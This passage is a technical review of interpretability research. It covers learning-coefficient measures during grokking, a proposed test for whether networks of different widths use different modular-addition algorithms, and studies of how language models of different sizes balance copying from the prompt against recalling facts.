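Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training for a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. After the network had memorised its training pairs, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time, while validation accuracy rose sharply. They calculated the LLC from the training data alone, so the curve showed this change without held-out examples. That would be useful when researchers don't know which new examples would expose memorisation.

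Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction. The trace moved with the LLC until the end of grokking. Once both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the trace began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network without changing its answers. Nobody has shown that this change is a switch to another circuit.

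Cullen and colleagues used very different sampler settings from Lakkapragada, although both studied addition modulo 53 with 40% of the pairs. Their step size was one-thirtieth of Lakkapragada's, and they set nβ to 30, while the standard formula gives about 160. They compare only runs with identical settings because the estimates depend so heavily on them.

Using identical sampler settings causes a different problem when the networks vary in width. Larger models usually need smaller steps, and steps that are too large inflate the LLC estimate. The sampler could therefore account for part of the rise in LLC with width that Cullen and colleagues reported. Tuning the sampler at each width would avoid this, but the settings would then differ between the networks being compared.

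To locate transitions in small networks that compress their inputs, Lakkapragada looked for stretches of training in which the loss fell by at least 10% of its total decrease. This method can't find a silent switch, because the loss stays smooth during one.

Looking for changes in the LLC curve itself avoids that limitation. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for small transformer language models in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. According to Cullen and colleagues, changes in the curve corresponded to new linguistic abilities and helped to show when certain circuits started to form. The stages included learning common pairs of words and, later, forming induction heads. The curve showed only where in training to look, so the researchers had to examine the models' predictions and attention heads to identify what developed at each stage.

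In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the LLC to study a switch away from generalisation. Their transformers, like the regression transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained, could generalise at first and later specialise in the training tasks. LLC estimates supported the explanation that the specialised solution fits the training tasks better but is more complex.

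An LLC for the whole network can hide opposite changes in two of its parts. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version that varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and keeps the rest fixed. It can also measure the loss on one kind of text instead of the whole training distribution. In a two-layer transformer, attention heads with different functions followed different curves during training. This version could help in studying competition between circuits if they use different components. If they share a layer, as in the transformer that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied, varying that layer's weights disturbs both.

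### Other ways to measure complexity

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress a trained network without changing its performance much. The compressed size rose as networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks without regularisation stayed complex and did not generalise. Compression doesn't depend on the SGLD sampler, so its agreement with the LLC on grokking makes it less likely that the fall in complexity is an artefact of the sampler.

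In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures Reveal Grokking Is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) measured how neurons share information. Neurons are redundant when several of them carry the same information, and synergistic when a group carries information that none of its members has alone. They found distinct phases in these quantities before networks grokked and used them to anticipate the transition, which Nanda and colleagues' measures could not do. But a change in synergy doesn't identify a circuit, and it could also occur when one algorithm spreads over more neurons.

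### Why one complexity score is not enough

Two different circuits can have the same LLC. If each depends on 40 independent directions in the weights and the loss rises quadratically along each of them, both have an LLC of 20, whatever they compute. A constant LLC is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same.

A lower LLC also doesn't always mean a simpler algorithm. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has a single parameter w between 0 and 1:

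output = w⁸ × (simple function) + (1 − w⁸) × (random lookup table)

At w = 0 the model is the lookup table, and at w = 1 it is the simple function. Moving w from 0 to 0.5 changes the mixture by 0.4%, whereas moving it from 1 to 0.5 replaces almost the whole function. The LLC is 1/16 for the lookup table and 1/2 for the simple function. Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that the LLC measures how complex a function is for a particular model to implement.

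This is why comparing raw LLCs across widths is a poor way to detect a switch. Dividing by the number of parameters doesn't solve the problem, because there is no general rule for how fast the LLC of an unchanged algorithm should grow. It is safer to track the LLC at each width separately, note when it changes, and then use other tests to find out what changed.

### Comparing two widths

Suppose two transformers, of widths 64 and 512, both add perfectly modulo 59. The following protocol would test whether the narrow one uses the Clock algorithm and the wide one the Pizza algorithm. It can be adapted to other pairs of algorithms.

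Researchers should first list the candidate algorithms and find inputs on which their predictions differ. Such inputs are easy to find for some tasks, such as the one in which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues swapped the labels in the context. The Clock and Pizza algorithms always give the same answer, so researchers have to compare margins instead, meaning how far the correct answer's logit is above the next highest.

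Researchers could keep one circle of the embedding, as Zhong and colleagues did, and sort the pairs by the distance between a and b on that circle. They would then divide the average margin over the farthest fifth of the pairs by the average over the nearest fifth. This ratio should be about 1 for the Clock and 0.16 for the Pizza.

Taking a ratio removes any difference in overall logit size between the widths. The researchers should repeat the test for each of a network's main circles and average the ratios.

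An ablation, which disables or replaces part of the network, can then test how the network combines its inputs, provided it would affect the candidate algorithms differently. Removing attention entirely would not distinguish them, because both need it to bring a and b together. In Nanda and colleagues' network, removing it raised the loss to 24.3. A better ablation replaces every attention weight with its average over all the pairs. The Pizza should keep working because it needs only the sum of the two inputs, while the Clock should lose most of its accuracy because it needs attention to multiply.

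Both tests need controls. One control is a network trained with fixed attention, which should look like a Pizza. If no pure Clock network is available, researchers would have to check the margin test on artificial logits calculated from the Clock formula.

Each width needs several random seeds, preferably at least ten. All the networks should train on the same pairs until they reach the same loss, so that differences in training progress aren't mistaken for effects of width. The researchers should keep every network that adds perfectly, including those whose embeddings are not circular, and count a network that fits neither algorithm as "neither".

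To check whether the difference between the widths could be chance, researchers can shuffle the width labels and see how often the average ratios differ by at least as much. Three networks per width are too few. There are only 20 ways to divide six networks into two groups of three, so even if width had no effect, there would be a 10% chance of a perfect separation in either direction. With ten networks per width, there are 184,756 ways to divide them.

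Researchers must also fix the decision rule before the test. For example, they could classify a network as a Pizza if its margin ratio is below 0.3 and its accuracy with averaged attention is at least 95%, and as a Clock if the ratio is above 0.85 and that accuracy is below 50%. These thresholds are arbitrary, and researchers should adjust them on the controls, not on the networks they are comparing.

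| Result | Conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| At least eight of ten narrow networks are Clocks, at least eight of ten wide ones are Pizzas, and shuffling gives a difference this large less than 1% of the time | Mechanism switch |
| The average ratios differ by more than chance, but many networks fall between the thresholds | Gradual shift in a mixture |
| At least eight of ten networks at both widths match the same candidate | No switch between these algorithms, even if the LLC or the frequencies differ |
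| The two tests disagree, or many networks match neither candidate | Undecided, and the list of candidates may be incomplete |

If the first result occurs, repeating the tests at widths 128 and 256 would show whether the switch is abrupt or the margin ratio falls steadily as the networks widen.

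## Observations of pretrained language models of different sizes

Nobody appears to have shown that extra capacity makes one circuit displace another in a pretrained language model. Several studies found that the balance between two mechanisms differs between small and large models, but those models usually differ in more than size. The studies also use only one training run per model, so unlike many experiments with toy networks, they don't show how much the results vary between random seeds.

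### What a difference between sizes can mean

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and a width of 768. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers with 32 heads each and a width of 4,096, and it trained on different text. Any of these differences could explain a difference in the two models' behavior. Comparisons within the Pythia family leave fewer possible explanations, because all its models trained on 300 billion tokens of the same text. Depth and the number of heads still vary, though, and they don't always increase with size. For example, Pythia-1b has 16 layers, while the smaller Pythia-410m has 24.

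Researchers can switch off an attention head to see what it contributes to one model, but this doesn't explain why another model's heads behave differently. Comparing pretrained models of different sizes can therefore show that they differ, but can't by itself show that capacity caused the difference. If models of very different sizes work in the same way, that is evidence against an effect of size.

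There are also three kinds of difference that are easy to confuse:

- **The same algorithm in different components.** The large model copies a word by the same steps as the small one, but uses other heads or more of them.
- **A different mixture of the same algorithms.** Both models can copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from training, but the large model relies more on recall.
- **A new algorithm.** The large model uses a procedure that the small one doesn't have.

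A change in a model's mixture of algorithms counts as a mechanism switch only if a different algorithm ends up producing the answer. Moving the same algorithm to other components does not count.

### Recalling a fact or copying a false one

The best-studied competition in language models is between recalling a fact from training and copying a contradictory statement from the prompt. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on about 63,000 prompts that create this conflict. One prompt, for example, states that London is the capital of Poland and then asks for Poland's capital. The model answers Warsaw if it recalls the fact and London if it copies the prompt. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, first for countries common in the training text and then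 for rarer ones.

In Pythia-1.4b, they found a single attention head that promotes the memorised answer. Reversing and slightly weakening its output raised the share of copied answers from 26% to 86% and cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50%. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found a similar asymmetry in three other architectures, where inducing copying was easier than restoring recall.

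These interventions show that both mechanisms can exist in the same model. But Yu and colleagues looked for such heads only in three of their largest models, so they showed how the models' answers change with size, but not how the strength of the circuits does.

A simpler explanation for the trend is that small models don't know the facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, with six kinds of fact, and also tested each model without the false statement. Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% at 160 million parameters to 53% at 12 billion. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 0% on naming who wrote a book, so on those questions they had no recalled answer that could compete with the prompt.

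Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85% of them. For capitals, the rank correlation between model size and the share of memorised answers was 0.48 across all 31 models. It was 0.82 within Pythia but only 0.14 among the post-trained Qwen3 models, which had further training, for example to follow instructions. For company headquarters, the correlation within Pythia was −0.56.

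The wording of the prompt could matter far more than model size. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the standard question format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". The balance between copying and recall therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a trend with size under one wording may disappear under another.

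### How a few heads shift the balance

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt states that Google developed the iPhone, then repeats the sentence without its last word. They found the attention heads that most favoured the true answer, Apple, and multiplied those heads' attention to "Google" by five. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and added a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

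| Model | True answers | True answers after strengthening key heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 22% |

The first two rows seem to show the same algorithms mixed in different proportions. GPT-2 small usually copies, but changing just two attention values makes it give the true answer half the time. The heads involved mainly lower the score of the false answer rather than raise the score of the true one. A model can therefore give a larger share of true answers because it suppresses copying more strongly, even if its recall is no better.

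Llama does not fit a simple trend with size. It is slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B but gave the true answer half as often, although the models' prompts were not identical. Using the original method, Dotsinski and colleagues also could not find a small group of heads in Llama that controlled the outcome.

They also found problems with the original prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small completed only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts correctly, compared with 9,137 for Pythia-6.9B. This unfairly favoured copying in the smaller model, but the effect was small. On a corrected set, GPT-2 small still gave the true answer only 5% of the time.

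A more serious problem is that over half of GPT-2's prompts were about cars or computers. Most of these required the model to name the company that makes a product, and the product's name often starts with the company's, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". A model could get the true answer by copying it from the product's name, so some of the apparent recall may be another form of copying.

Wording also mattered. When the second sentence was a question, GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time instead of 5%. This change is larger than the difference between GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, which has about 59 times as many parameters. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirms that changing the strength of attention heads shifts the share of true answers. There is therefore good evidence that models contain both mechanisms, but only weak evidence that size sets the balance between them.

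### Two mechanisms for learning from examples

In-context learning allows a better comparison because the evidence includes interventions on models of many sizes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, account for most in-context learning. It cautioned that the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

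In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task a set of examples shares. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including seven from the Pythia family. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples and measured how much restoring each head's usual output helped the model.

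They then disabled the top induction heads and, separately, the top function-vector heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks with ten examples per prompt. Heads that score highly as one kind also tend to score fairly highly as the other, so to separate the effects they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when disabling induction heads, and vice versa.

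In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more damage than disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. The gap between the two effects widened with model size. Since the smallest model already uses both kinds of head, the results support the view that larger models change how much they rely on each kind, rather than learning a new algorithm.

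However, the results for the smaller models depend on very few heads. The smallest model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head, compared with about 20 in Pythia-6.9B.

The result also depends on the measure. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test with the measure from the 2022 work, which compares how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

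Training time could explain part of the trend. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed the other way. Larger models may be further through this change after training on the same amount of text. Davies and colleagues' comparison of transformers after a fixed number of steps had the same weakness. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing earlier checkpoints of the large Pythia models with fully trained small ones that have the same loss.

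### One copying algorithm with more routes

Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that differed in their connections but not in function. They also compared these circuits across five Pythia models. Model size accounted for 92.3% of the variance in functional measures, and word frequency for only 3.4%.

The 92.3% can't be attributed to capacity, because the models also differ in the number of possible connections between components, in how accurately they copy to begin with, and in how many redundant routes they have. The researchers acknowledge that five models are too few to separate these effects, but they suspect that initial copying accuracy matters most. The smallest model copied correctly only 30–67% of the time, depending on word frequency, while the others managed at least 92.9%, so one weak model may account for much of the variance.

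The number of possible connections may also matter. Pythia-160m has about 11,500 and Pythia-1b has about 10,000, and their circuits behave similarly even though Pythia-1b has about six times as many parameters.

Pooling models of different sizes can also create correlations that don't exist within any one of them. Across all 75 circuits, the share of connections common to every word-frequency condition correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's size relative to the whole network, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01.

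The copying algorithm, which relies on induction heads, looks much the same in every model above 70 million parameters. The number of interchangeable routes seems to change with size. The connections common to all five conditions alone recovered 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model, but only 14% in the largest. The shared core, which consists of connections found in at least three conditions, recovered nearly all the performance of the larger models' circuits. This is good evidence that different components implement the same algorithm.

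The control experiment shows what a real difference looks like. Its two rules were copying from the prompt and using a memorised table, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But connections specific to one word-frequency condition were 81–97% as useful on the others.

This test works only within a single model, because a head in one model has no natural counterpart in another. To compare sizes, researchers would have to run it separately in each model and check whether copying and recall are equally distinct in all of them. They would also need to count only the selected connections. A laxer test, which keeps everything a selected component sends out, overstated the accuracy of the common connections by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A bias that grows with model size could easily be mistaken for an effect of capacity.

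### Attention design and size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: identifying which of two named people receives an object, continuing a repeated sequence, and completing a fact. For each task, Venkatesh disabled attention heads one after another, starting with the most important, until performance fell by 80%.

| Task | Heads disabled in Pythia (160M, 1.4B, 6.9B) | Heads disabled in Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 7B) |
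| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying the recipient | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a sequence | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Completing facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Model family predicts these numbers much better than model size does. Venkatesh attributes this to the design of attention. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys and values, which determine where attention goes and what information it moves, while groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share keys and values.

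However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of attention because it includes only one model family for each design. Venkatesh points out that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too, since Qwen2.5 received questions and Pythia received sentences to complete. In experiments by Dotsinski and colleagues, that kind of change in prompt format changed GPT-2 small's share of true answers by 45 percentage points.

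Counting heads may also exaggerate the contrast. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in a layer share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects six heads.

Within Qwen2.5, the paper reports an abrupt change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Disabling all the attention heads in the first layer reduced factual accuracy by 36% in the smallest model but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. The larger drops could reflect a new algorithm for recall, or the first layer may do general processing that many tasks need, since in both larger models it also contains the most important head for identifying the recipient. The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of disabled heads for the smallest model, eight in the text and one in the table. The experiments locate important heads but don't test what they compute, so they support at most the claim that the models use different components.

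The choice of test can also make an algorithm seem to appear only in larger models. Venkatesh found no working copying circuit in Pythia-160M, which did worse than chance on repeated sequences. Yet Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a Pythia model of the same size copied almost perfectly. Their prompts repeated five tokens before the one the model had to predict, whereas Venkatesh's repeated only one. A model of this size may have the algorithm but need more repeated tokens to use it.

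### Varying only the width

Of the models in these studies, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1.4b come closest to differing only in width. Both have 24 layers with 16 heads each and were trained on the same text, but their widths are 1,024 and 2,048. They use the same basic copying algorithm. The larger model's copying circuits contain 2.8% of the possible connections, compared with 4.4% in the smaller one. But Bayat Makou and colleagues used a cutoff for unimportant connections 2.5 times as high in the larger model, and a change of that size can by itself shrink a circuit by a factor of two or three.

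The balance between copying and recall may differ more between the models. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an unrelated passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. The passage made Pythia-410m copy the false answer less often and Pythia-1.4b copy it more often. This difference could be due to width or to chance, since there was only one training run per model.

Researchers could isolate the effect of capacity by training 24-layer models with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 on identical text in the same order. These models would have about 75 million, 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. Each width would need several random seeds and a method such as maximal-update parameterisation to stop wider models from learning more lazily.

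Even in this family, changing the width would also change the number of heads per layer or the size of each head, because a transformer's width normally equals the product of the two. The researchers could train one set of models with a fixed number of heads and another with a fixed head size. An effect that appeared in both sets would probably come from the width itself.

Larger models know more real facts, so the training text should include invented facts, each repeated a set number of times. The researchers would keep only the facts that every model can complete, contradict them in the prompt using several wordings, and record which answer each model gives. They would then disable the memory and copying heads in turn to measure how much each answer depends on them. Comparing models at equal loss, as well as after equal amounts of text, would separate the effect of width from the effect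 of faster learning.

Another check would be to vary the number of invented facts at a fixed width. If a lack of storage limits recall, adding facts should make a model copy more, and widening the model should reverse this. Interference between tasks could have a similar effect, as it may have when Huang and colleagues mixed addition with random answers, so researchers would also need to measure how much each model has stored.

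If wider models recalled more under every wording, and disabling their memory heads did more damage, then width would have changed the mixture of recall and copying. Showing that width produces a new algorithm would require finding a procedure that wide models use and narrow ones lack, even after training to the same loss. If width only moved the same algorithms to other components, the models should still use recall and copying in the same proportions.
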